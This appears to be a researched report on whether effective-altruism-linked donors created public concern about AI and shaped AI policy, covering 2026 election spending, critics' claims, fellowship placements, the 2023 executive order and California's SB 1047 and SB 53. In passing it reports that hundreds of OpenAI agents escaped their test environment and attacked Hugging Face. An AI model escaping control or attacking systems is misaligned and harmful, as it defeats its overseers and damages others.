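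Schmidt Sciences, the research charity of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, announced $10 million for AI safety science in February 2025, about a third of Coefficient Giving's grant to FAR.AI that year. Government funding has at times matched the donors'. Britain started its AI safety body with £100 million in 2023, roughly what the four main EA funds had given to the field in 2022, while Congress gave its American counterpart only about $10 million for 2024. EA-linked donors dominate philanthropy for AI safety, but it is much less clear whether they outspend the industry on politics.

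### Where Anthropic's money belongs

Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, the nonprofit in the Public First network. The company says nobody may use the money to influence a candidate's election, according to The New Republic's *What All the AI Spending in This Ohio District Race*. The condition restricts less than it seems to, because a gift for public education frees other donors' money for elections. The New Republic also doubts that the network was only educating voters, since the network backed both the Republican and the Democrat in one Ohio race.

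Public First Action had raised $80 million before the election, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. That leaves about $40 million without Anthropic's condition, yet Public First reports spending more than $63 million on the midterms. The other $23 million could have come from later donations or from gifts made directly to its super PACs, such as the $1 million from Dario Amodei that Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*. Or the $63 million may include adverts about AI policy that didn't ask for anyone's vote, which Anthropic's money could pay for.

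Anthropic also gave $900,000 to Democratic committees and voter-turnout efforts in its home state of California days before the election, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Anthropic’s $900,000 California Democrats donation explained* (2026), which cites the New York Post.

People who count this as EA money point to Anthropic's ties to the movement and to Public First's support for the kind of rules that many EA-funded groups want. Leicht, who writes about AI politics and is sympathetic to the cause, describes Anthropic's political spending and its employees' coming fortunes as "AI safety money" in *The Flood*. The Bull Moose Project, which is hostile to the cause, also groups the company with EA donors.

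This is arguably industry money, because a company worth about a trillion dollars is spending it to shape the rules for its own products. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* describes both networks as funded by the AI industry. The campaigner Colin McGlynn told the magazine he would rather neither network existed, but preferred to have some money on the side of regulation. Strict rules can also benefit a company that already meets them, so its support for regulation doesn't prove a charitable motive.

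Whether Anthropic is counted as industry or EA can change which side supplied more money. Leading the Future, Build American AI, the California committees and the reported lobbying of five other companies come to about $107 million. Anthropic and Amodei add about $48 million. The EA side has $40 million from Public First Action's remaining donors and the $3–71 million of public-facing grants. The industry supplied between 58% and 78% of the total if Anthropic is included in it, but only 40% to 54% if Anthropic counts as EA, in which case the EA side may have supplied more. Both calculations treat Public First Action's other donors as EA-linked, which probably overstates the EA side's share, because the nonprofit doesn't have to disclose who they are.

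Anthropic's money should be grouped with the industry's when assessing the charge that EA philanthropists manufactured concern, because Moskovitz and Tallinn didn't give it and the company has its own reasons to spend. It should be grouped with Public First's when adding up the money spent to argue for stricter rules. Either way, nearly all of this political money dates from August 2025 or later, so it can't explain earlier worries.

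The table leaves out the donors' wider political giving. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in this election cycle, mainly to Republicans. The Bull Moose Project attributes $135 million in political donations to Moskovitz. AI was at most one of the reasons for these donations.

| Side | Spending | Amount | Period | Gaps |
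|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 2025–26 election cycle | Final recipients of some money unclear |
| Industry | Build American AI | $10 million | Campaign budget | Donors undisclosed; may overlap with the row above |
| Industry | California Leads and Meta's California committee | $19.6 million | 2026 | Meta's spending in other states; not all about AI |
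| Industry | Federal lobbying by OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia | At least $23 million | Parts of January–September 2026 | First half for Meta and Nvidia; third quarter for Google and Microsoft; covers all subjects |
| Industry | Product advertising | **Unknown** | | No published total |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $40 million | 2026 | Use of the money not itemised |
| Anthropic | Federal lobbying | $5.6 million | January–September 2026 | Last quarter; covers all subjects |
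| Anthropic | California Democrats, and Amodei's own gift | $1.9 million | 2026 | Other employees' donations |
| Safeguards | Other donors to Public First Action | About $40 million | To mid-2026 or later | Most donors undisclosed; money raised, not spent |
| EA-linked | Public-facing grants from Coefficient Giving and Tallinn's fund | $3–71 million | 2025 | Other funders; all of 2026 |
| EA-linked | Policy research and advocacy grants | At least $43.5 million, left out of the shares above | 2025 | Covers about a fifth of the year's published grants; no matching figure for companies' policy staff |

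## Who says the money manufactures concern about AI, and what do they claim?

Critics of EA-linked funding for AI safety make at least four claims and often shift between them. Some say donors created the public's fear. Others say talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, or helps AI companies get rules their rivals can't meet. And some say a single network plans the warnings. Each claim could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

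### A fear built from the top down

Nirit Weiss-Blatt has made the most detailed case that concern about extinction is artificial. In Techdirt's *2023*, her review of that year's "AI panic", she argued that a "well-oiled 'x-risk' machine" stood behind the people who had suddenly become media heroes. Her evidence was the donors' grant lists, from which she counted only money for existential risk, so grants for more ordinary problems such as jobs, privacy, fairness and disinformation did not inflate her total. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that she later mapped hundreds of groups and concluded that they were not "a grassroots movement" but "a top down one".

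David Sacks, then President Trump's AI and crypto czar, went much further than Weiss-Blatt in November 2025. He called the donors and their grantees a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and argued that their "propaganda money" had turned Americans against AI, citing polls in which people in China are far more positive about it. A few donors could easily have built a movement, as Weiss-Blatt claims, without causing a whole country to distrust AI.

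Critics outside Trump's circle also make versions of the argument. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, which is close to Germany's liberal party, argues that discussion of existential risk "did not arise organically" and that a well-funded network shaped it. *The Effective Altruism Trojan Horse at Harvard*, in the conservative student magazine The Harvard Salient, describes how paid organisers recruit undergraduates and what jobs await the students they win over. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* asks only that journalists tell readers how far the EA and rationalist communities shape the debate.

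Some people who sympathise with the movement concede part of this. In an AFP report carried by Khaleej Times, Nadav Brandes, a geneticist at an EA conference in New York, said that without the movement's pioneers "nobody would still today take this issue very seriously". Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says that work on AI safety traditionally "excluded the public by design". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade on groups that urged elite institutions to take the risk seriously, and advocates have only recently turned to paid online creators.

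The strongest version of the claim is about experts rather than advertising. In this version, the public heard about extinction from experts who seemed unconnected, although the same donors had paid for their work.

Open Philanthropy's spokesperson told Roytburg that AI could bring huge benefits but also "some unprecedented risks", and that the organization funded "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage them. This explains the funder's motives but doesn't address how its money affected the debate. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a newsletter on EA, gave a more useful reply. He said most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about. If he is right, the donors can't be responsible for most of the distrust Sacks complained about, though they may be responsible for the part that concerns extinction.

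A concern can also start with a small group of people without being artificial. Hardly anyone worried about the ozone layer until a few chemists correctly warned that it was at risk.

### Attention taken from present harms

The second claim came first from researchers who study AI's existing effects on people. When the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a pause in March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two of their co-authors replied that it ignored exploited workers, synthetic media and the growing power of a few companies. They also criticized longtermism, one of the ideas behind EA funding, for focusing on hypothetical dangers.

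The best-argued recent version, *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), is about companies instead. Writing for AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that investigates automated decision-making, Kayser-Bril compares AI executives with the cigarette makers who, from 1953, resisted regulation by asking for more research. He says AI executives do the reverse by announcing a danger so vast that discrimination and deepfakes look minor beside it, and then presenting themselves as the only people able to control it.

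Kayser-Bril's main evidence is timing. He cites American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 that discussed AI's risks without mentioning the collapse of society. In September 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning and seconds later praised voluntary rules designed by the companies. Within months, he writes, she was pushing to weaken much of the Act.

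Those dates fit his explanation, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 also came out between 2021 and September 2023, which gave politicians another reason to revise their list of risks. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that the executives made a secret agreement.

He never mentions EA donors, but his argument can be extended to them. He attributes the May 2023 statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who were among its signatories. The Center for AI Safety published it, and Coefficient Giving has funded the centre. Someone extending the argument would have to show that the donors wanted attention to shift away from present harms, or at least that attention did shift.

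The direct reply is that people can worry about both. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a "Hoax Buster," Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* quotes Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, who wants AI companies held accountable for harm they have already done and strict rules to prevent future harm. Transformer suggests that present grievances could be the "gateway" to people taking existential risk seriously. If so, talk of jobs and electricity bills would help the donors' cause rather than compete with it.

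### Rules that rivals cannot meet

Regulatory capture means a company gets the state to write rules that serve the company. Suppose a law required every AI developer to spend $5 million a year on outside audits. A company with revenue in the tens of billions could easily afford this, while a start-up that had raised $10 million might have to close. Rules that made developers responsible for a model after its release would be even harder on companies that publish their models for anyone to download, because they can't take a model back.

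On this view, frightening the public is a way to get such laws passed. Senator Ted Cruz and JD Vance had made versions of the argument by the end of 2024. According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), Sacks and the other hosts of the *All-In* podcast suggested in September 2026 that the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop", tied to the election season and to growing competition from open-source AI.

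Trump attacks the same people with the opposite argument. In a post quoted in The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". A rule that bankrupted Anthropic would not protect it from its competitors, so the critics need to say which rules they mean. A light audit requirement and a long halt to development would have very different effects on the largest companies.

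Regulatory capture is unconvincing as an account of the whole industry. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that the heads of Nvidia and Microsoft are trying to promote a more positive message about AI. If fear of extinction were good for business, more of the biggest companies would be spreading it. The claim is much more plausible about Anthropic, because it markets itself as the careful company and spends money to get stricter rules.

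Even if Anthropic wants to handicap its rivals, that doesn't show that EA donors paid for warnings about AI to help it. Jaan Tallinn's shares in Anthropic give him a financial reason to want it protected, but also a reason to oppose a slowdown that would hurt its growth. To show that donors meant to help Anthropic, a critic would have to find grants that helped it against its rivals and that the donors' fear of AI wouldn't explain just as well.

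### How the charge became official

Sacks had been promoting the case against EA money from inside the government for months before September 2026. In April The Dossier, a right-wing newsletter, accused EA "operatives" of setting up a fake grassroots group called Humans First to win over conservatives. Sacks shared the story and Elon Musk called its contents "troubling". According to The Dossier, NBC News acknowledged that staff of the Center for AI Safety had founded the group. If so, the two organizations had people in common, which is a closer link than a shared donor. Humans First also employs someone to build a "left coalition", according to Transformer, so conservatives were not its only audience.

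The charge spread much further after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September and warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to DataRepublican's *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, right-wing accounts on X suspected a campaign, looked up who funded the groups calling for a slowdown, and kept finding the label "effective altruism". On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon backed him.

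Trump responded on Monday 14 September, writing that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX", like the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. He called efforts to limit AI part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). In another post he said Americans would soon learn that the people warning about AI were "working for people" who didn't have the country's best interests in mind, as Mother Jones' *The Trump administration's hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) reports. These posts blamed Democrats and unnamed paymasters. Speaker Mike Johnson was much milder the next day. He said the hoax was the idea that everyone would be dead in ten years, which dismisses the prediction without claiming that anyone was paid to make it.

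In *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, Scribner (2026) reports that the Defense Department attacked the movement by name on X. The post, from the account of the department's chief technology officer, read "Americanism, not effective altruism" over a picture of Trump saluting. Emil Michael, the under secretary who holds that position, told Fox News that the push for AI safety "comes from a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has called it "defective altruism". The department was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused in February to lift its limits on military uses of its Claude models.

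The following week a memo against EA circulated inside the White House. Curi and Caputo, who obtained it for Axios, attribute it to "a Trump political adviser who doesn't work for the White House", but they don't name the adviser or say who commissioned the memo. AFP later called it "a White House memo", which makes it sound official. White House staff read it, but nobody has shown that the White House wrote or adopted it.

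The memo's author claimed that EA "built the AI-doom pipeline" and accused its members of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". A section called "The Anthropic knot" described the marriage between Daniela Amodei and Holden Karnofsky. Much of the rest dealt with abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds. Those subjects may damage the movement's reputation, but they have no bearing on whether its donors changed anyone's opinion of AI.

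Peter Singer, whom the memo's author calls the movement's philosophical reference point, replied in a column, *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*. He thinks this description exaggerates his importance, and says he has often objected to the attention some members give to extinction by AI. He also cites a 2024 survey of about 1,850 people in the movement, in which 61% would put the movement's resources into the present suffering of people and animals, and 35% into long-term causes, which then included AI safety. The survey weakens the idea that the movement is devoted to AI, but it measures members' views, and a few donors decide where most of the money goes.

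### The Stanford Review's case for coordination

In October 2026 The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, published the fullest argument that EA's members planned the summer's warnings together. It alleges a "premeditated effort" to win support for a government-imposed slowdown, using three events: the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and Coxon's resignation.

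About 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter in which they asked the government to slow the "frontier of automated AI development". It appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack. The letter credited two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, with "organizational support". The Review traces both to EA through grants, past jobs, political donations and accounts on the EA Forum.

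The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute both fund Encode. The Review doesn't report how much of Encode's budget they provide, so readers can't tell whether Encode could survive without them. The Review also exaggerates Tallinn's control over the institute by saying that he founded and currently leads both funders. He co-founded the institute and sits on its board, but the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre run it, and most of its wealth came from Vitalik Buterin.

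The case against Guidelight is weaker. One of its leaders, Page Hedley, has had an EA Forum account since 2015, spoke at an EA conference in 2016 and was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. These ties are substantial. The Review adds that Longview received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, but that fund closed in 2022, at least a year before Hedley worked at Longview.

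The Review connects the other leader, Steven Adler, to EA through a job at the Roots of Progress Institute, whose founder it calls an effective altruist. The institute exists to promote technological progress, so working there is weak evidence that Adler wants less of it. The Review also cites Adler's donation to a political committee that gets most of its money from Public First, which Anthropic helps to fund. This suggests that Adler and Anthropic agree about AI policy, but they could have made their donations without ever speaking to each other.

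The Review leaves out Hedley and Adler's most relevant jobs, which were at OpenAI, where Adler worked on safety. As former employees of an AI company, they have an obvious reason to help current employees write a letter about AI companies, whoever funded their later careers.

Other items in the case are even less relevant. The Review lists whom the founder of Redwood Research once dated. It reports that Anthropic is the largest campaign contributor to one congressman and the second largest to another, both of whom introduced AI bills in July. It doesn't give the amounts, and the money comes from a company rather than a philanthropic donor. It also says that more than 1,200 OpenAI agents "colluded" to escape their test environment, but METR, one of the two groups that investigated the attack, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

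A list of ties like this is weaker evidence of joint planning than it appears, because AI safety is a small field with one dominant funder. Suppose that four in five groups in the field have received money from Coefficient Giving. Two groups picked at random would then share that funder 64% of the time, even if they had never been in contact. If groups that plan campaigns together always shared this funder, learning that two groups share it would raise an estimated 50% chance of joint planning only to 61%, and a 10% chance to about 15%.

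Each additional tie adds less evidence than one might expect, because the ties tend to occur together. Someone who attended an EA conference in 2016 is more likely to have an EA Forum account, to have worked at an EA-funded group and to be friends with others who did, so treating each tie as separate evidence counts the same fact several times. The Review also searched jobs, grants, donations, marriages and online accounts, and a search that wide will find something about almost anyone in the field. The Review would have needed a comparison, for example with EA-linked people who didn't support a slowdown.

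Peter Thiel co-founded the paper, and David Sacks was on its staff as a student. Sacks's old student job doesn't show that the investigation is part of the administration's campaign, though by the paper's own method it would.

Shared funders and past jobs show that people had the opportunity to coordinate and probably saw AI in similar ways. They also reveal conflicts of interest that readers should know about. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, and Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the Hugging Face investigation, used to work for Coefficient Giving. A newspaper that calls such an investigation independent should mention these ties. But the ties can't show that anyone gave instructions or that the findings were wrong. OpenAI itself had disclosed the attack five weeks before the investigators published anything.

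The Review's best evidence is the timing of Coxon's resignation announcement. The *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted it. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three other accounts reposted him within 15 minutes. Two of the accounts belonged to Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* scenario. Coxon clearly planned the announcement, and some people in the field probably knew about it in advance.

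Planning a resignation announcement is ordinary, however, and doesn't explain why so many people read this one. Coxon's announcement passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million, according to Fortune (2026). If a network could produce 100 million views whenever it wanted, you would expect it to have done so for those posts too. The critics can answer that it hadn't organised those earlier resignations. But by the time of Coxon's, AI agents had broken into a real company, which made such a warning far easier to believe.

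The Review treats Musk's support for Amodei's essay as a late step in an orchestrated sequence, but in April Musk had helped spread The Dossier's accusations against the same network. He may simply have agreed with Amodei. The letter *Pacing the Frontier* and Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* have similar titles, but that doesn't show there was a secret plan either, since the letter had been public for more than six weeks when Amodei wrote the essay.

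Proving the Review's claim would take different evidence, such as a draft of the letter or a media plan from before the attack, a grant made specifically for the campaign, or messages in which one group told another what to publish and when. The letter could well have come from advocates who saw an opportunity after the attack and cooperated openly. Most open letters involve that kind of coordination, and it is a much less serious accusation than planning the campaign before the attack.

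### Why a funder's motive doesn't settle it

A warning about AI can be true even if the people giving it profit from the fear it causes, so checking it means looking at the evidence. Adelstein told Roytburg that wealthy people taking a risk seriously "isn't an argument against it". An Economist leader, carried by the Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, complained that critics of AI doomerism find it easier "to play the nerd than the ball", though it also found some of EA's conclusions odd.

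By the same rule, neither Trump's investments nor the motive attributed to the attacks on EA shows that he is wrong about the danger. Trump has put millions of dollars into shares of companies with AI projects, according to The New Republic. In *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) describes the attacks on EA as a way to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation.

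But when defenders use this argument, they often don't address Sacks's charge, which is about influence. A warning can be true and still have reached its audience because of money. Suppose two dangers are equally serious, and donors spend a billion dollars on one and nothing on the other. The public will probably worry more about the first, even if everything the donors paid for is accurate. Anyone who cares how a democracy sets its priorities has a reason to object to that, including people who are themselves afraid of AI.

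Whether the warning is true also matters when someone calls the concern "manufactured", because the word implies that people would worry much less if they judged for themselves. Weiss-Blatt's criticism rests partly on a judgement about whether the warning is true. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), she attacks a documentary for presenting the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and Eliezer Yudkowsky as if they had equal standing. That is false balance only if the evidence overwhelmingly favours one side, and grant records can't show whether it does.

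A speaker's motive matters when listeners can't check the claim. Most people can't assess an estimate of extinction risk, so they have to trust whoever gives it, and it's reasonable for them to ask who pays that person.

### What each claim predicts

The four claims predict different things about when and where concern rises, what people fear and who is warning them. The most obvious rival explanation is that people worry because they have used AI, seen it improve and read about incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. An observation helps test the claims only if this explanation predicts something different.

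| Claim | Timing | Content of the worry | Countries | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donors created the concern | Concern rises after funded campaigns and experts reach the public, even in months without new products or incidents | Extinction and loss of control dominate, ahead of jobs, cheating and privacy | Worry is greatest where the donors spend most, among countries that use AI to a similar extent | Most prominent people who warn of extinction depend on the donors, and independent experts are much calmer |
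| The money diverts attention | Coverage of present harms, and laws against them, decline as talk of extinction grows | People who hear about extinction then worry less about bias or fraud | Governments that adopt the language of extinction do less about present harms | Funded groups ignore or oppose rules on present harms |
| Fear serves AI companies | Companies warn more loudly when rivals catch up or when they can influence a new law | Proposals carry high fixed costs or restrict open models, and spare the companies that suggested them | Companies push hardest where such rules would exclude their rivals | Companies that would gain from the rules give warnings, and those that would lose deny the danger |
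| A network plans the warnings | Drafts, grants and media plans date from before the events that supposedly prompted the warnings | Separate groups use the same wording and make the same demands | Campaigns appear together where the network has groups, and rarely elsewhere | The people who start a campaign belong to the network, and outsiders join late or not at all |

Timing is the easiest of these to misuse. Critics can reasonably assume a delay between the grants and their effect, but they should specify its length before looking at the polls. If any delay is allowed, almost any rise in concern will follow some grant.

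## Has the money shaped AI policy in government?

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. This is still the best-documented case of EA-linked money reaching the people who write AI policy. It leaves little doubt that the donors bought access, but it is much harder to establish whether they also changed the laws.

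### The Horizon fellowship

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, recruits people who know about AI or other new technologies, gives them ten weeks of part-time policy training and helps match them with a government office that wants their expertise. Horizon then pays their salaries for one or two years, at no cost to the office. A listing on a Rutgers University job board offers between $78,000 and more than $190,000 a year. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to fund such placements.

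Open Philanthropy began the Horizon fellowship programme itself. In January 2022 it recommended $2,869,940 for a first group of 15 fellows, or about $190,000 each including training and other costs. Five of them worked in government and ten at think tanks and research centres. By the autumn of 2023, the three senators Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, relied on to lead on AI legislation with him (Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young) each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

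Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight told Politico that this was a conflict of interest. He thought fellows should not work on subjects where their funders have policy goals, or draft laws that might benefit their backers. He had reason to worry, because Dustin Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, sat on Anthropic's four-member board. Open Philanthropy said, however, that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected to the lack of disclosure. He compared the arrangement to a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy experts in Congress through a foundation that seemed independent.

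Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the fellowship doesn't pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risks or steer fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. But Politico found a document from August 2022 in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". This weakens the denial of screening, at least for the first years, although Open Philanthropy also welcomed "ideological diversity" in the document and required no particular worldview. Horizon later advertised its 2025 fellowship on the EA Forum, in *Applications are now open for the 2025 Horizon Fellowship cohort*, but the Rutgers listing suggests that it also recruits well outside the movement.

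The Senate offices played down the fellows' influence. Blumenthal's and Heinrich's spokespeople said the senators made their own decisions. Young's office said its fellow worked mainly on biotechnology, and an aide on the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had mostly dealt with a law on computer chips. These answers are plausible but slightly understate the fellows' influence. In an office with no other AI specialist, whoever writes the briefing has a large say in which options the senator considers. The shortage of AI specialists has continued. Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, found that no member of the House appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI.

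Horizon and Open Philanthropy both pointed out that other groups also pay for congressional fellows. One of them, TechCongress, has placed 140 technology experts in congressional offices and copied its model from a fellowship for health professionals, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). Though such funding is ordinary, it was less so for one donor with ties to AI companies to pay for Horizon's entire first group of fellows. TechCongress is also a slightly less independent comparison than it looks, because Horizon has given it $240,000, according to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*.

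Zwetsloot would not tell Politico how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* record about $30.1 million for Horizon from 2022 to 2024, of which Good Ventures gave $11.8 million, or 39%. Another 59% came through donor-advised funds, which hide the donor, so some of it may also have come from Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

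### RAND, Georgetown and the 2023 executive order

A donor-funded fellow in a senator's office is evidence of access. Donors have influenced the agenda if officials take up a subject or proposal they would otherwise have ignored, and have influenced the outcome if the resulting law differs from what it would otherwise have been. Each of these claims needs more evidence than the one before. EA-funded work came closest to achieving all three with the 2023 executive order on AI.

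RAND is a think tank that has advised the US government since the 1940s. In the spring of 2023, Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million for research on AI risk and $10 million for biosecurity, to spend at the discretion of its chief executive, Jason Matheny. Matheny was previously the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely, and then worked on technology policy in the Biden White House. While running RAND, he also joined Horizon's board and the trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

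In the same month as RAND's AI grant, Jeff Alstott, a senior scientist there, wrote a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI. He told contacts in the Omidyar Network that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties, and asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND said he asked this because the plan was unfinished. Alstott testified in the Senate in September 2023, and Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

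President Biden signed the executive order on 30 October 2023. Section 4 required developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. Politico later reported that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for that section. Ted Cruz summarised this reporting in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Another Politico article, *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, described "extensive input" from senior RAND staff. Matheny had acknowledged before the signing that RAND was helping, so nobody seriously disputes its access.

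Cruz claimed more than access, writing that the order contained all six recommendations from Alstott's testimony. But Alstott testified only six weeks before the signing, when RAND may already have been sending drafts to the White House. He could have been recommending in public what he knew officials had accepted in private, or what they had already planned to do. Cruz is also a hostile and sometimes careless source. He called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", which it has never been, and described all of RAND's funding as money for AI when most of it was for biosecurity.

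RAND's spokesperson said strict rules prevent any funder from influencing its analysis. But Politico's *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023) reported a wave of concern among RAND's staff about these ties.

The White House also had its own reasons to act. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out in the year before the order, and the leading companies had already promised the administration that they would test their models. RAND's drafts may have determined much of what section 4 required, but the White House would probably have issued some kind of order without them. Attention to extinction didn't crowd bias and privacy out of the order, though critics such as Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, had feared it would. Other sections dealt at length with discrimination, privacy and workers' rights.

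President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Two RAND researchers had warned in 2024 that a new president could overturn it and had urged Congress to consider something more permanent, but Congress did not act in time. Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included licensing in a bipartisan framework, which never became law. Politico did not trace the licensing idea to Alstott's plan.

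CSET's clearest link to policy is the people who moved from it into government. Records obtained for the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) show that Matheny, while at the White House, brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET under the same 1970 law that Horizon uses. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan, and the government reimbursed the university. He went on to help design the limits on selling advanced chips to China. Anthropic, which Moskovitz partly owned, later lobbied for such limits. But many people who never thought about extinction also supported keeping chips from China, and Buchanan said that he answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The newspaper concedes that donors often support people who already agree with them. The Trump administration has since withdrawn the rule on chip exports.

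### California, New York and Britain

In California, a bill's "sponsors" are the outside groups that propose it to a legislator and help get it passed. This makes it easier to see what funded groups do there than in Washington.

SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest AI models to take steps to prevent catastrophes. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* lists three sponsors: the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice (now Encode), and Economic Security California Action. EA-linked donors have funded the first two. The third, a progressive group from outside the movement, mainly wanted a public computing cluster for researchers.

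Concern about AI risk also reached government through personal contacts. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a partisan account that draws partly on anonymous sources, says that its writer's former girlfriend was asked to explain AI risk to Wiener and worked out what to say on the drive to his office. Wiener had also been attending salons in San Francisco about AI's future. He might have written a similar bill without any grants, though probably not one as detailed.

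The bill passed by 49 votes to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate. Elon Musk and the actors' union supported it, and Anthropic came to favor it after changes to the text. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Opponents argued in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* that it would hold back research, including safety research, and models that anyone can download. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, saying it covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security. Its supporters blamed investors close to him, especially Ron Conway, who had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall vote. They can't prove that. The bill failed despite having two funded sponsors and comfortable majorities in both houses.

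Newsom then convened an expert group on frontier AI. The first member he named was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on the group's report. Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored the bill. The Senate passed an earlier version of it by 37 votes to none.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. These risks include a model "evading the control" of its developer or user, a danger that EA-funded researchers have spent years trying to get officials to take seriously.

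Legislators removed or weakened much of the rest to satisfy opponents. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), they dropped independent audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed whistleblower protection for contractors. They also raised the annual revenue at which the full rules apply from $100 million to $500 million. That last change counts against the claim that safety groups write laws to protect big AI companies from start-ups, because it exempts most start-ups from the heaviest duties.

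Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, saying it would protect communities while letting the AI industry "continue to thrive" (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) credits a campaign over several years by Wiener and the three sponsors. Advocacy groups have an interest in claiming victories, but sponsors normally help to write and defend a bill, so this is the best evidence that EA-linked money contributed to a law still in force. The law also needed a panel that included a critic of its predecessor, and it probably helped that Anthropic, a leading developer, supported it. Anthropic was the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*.

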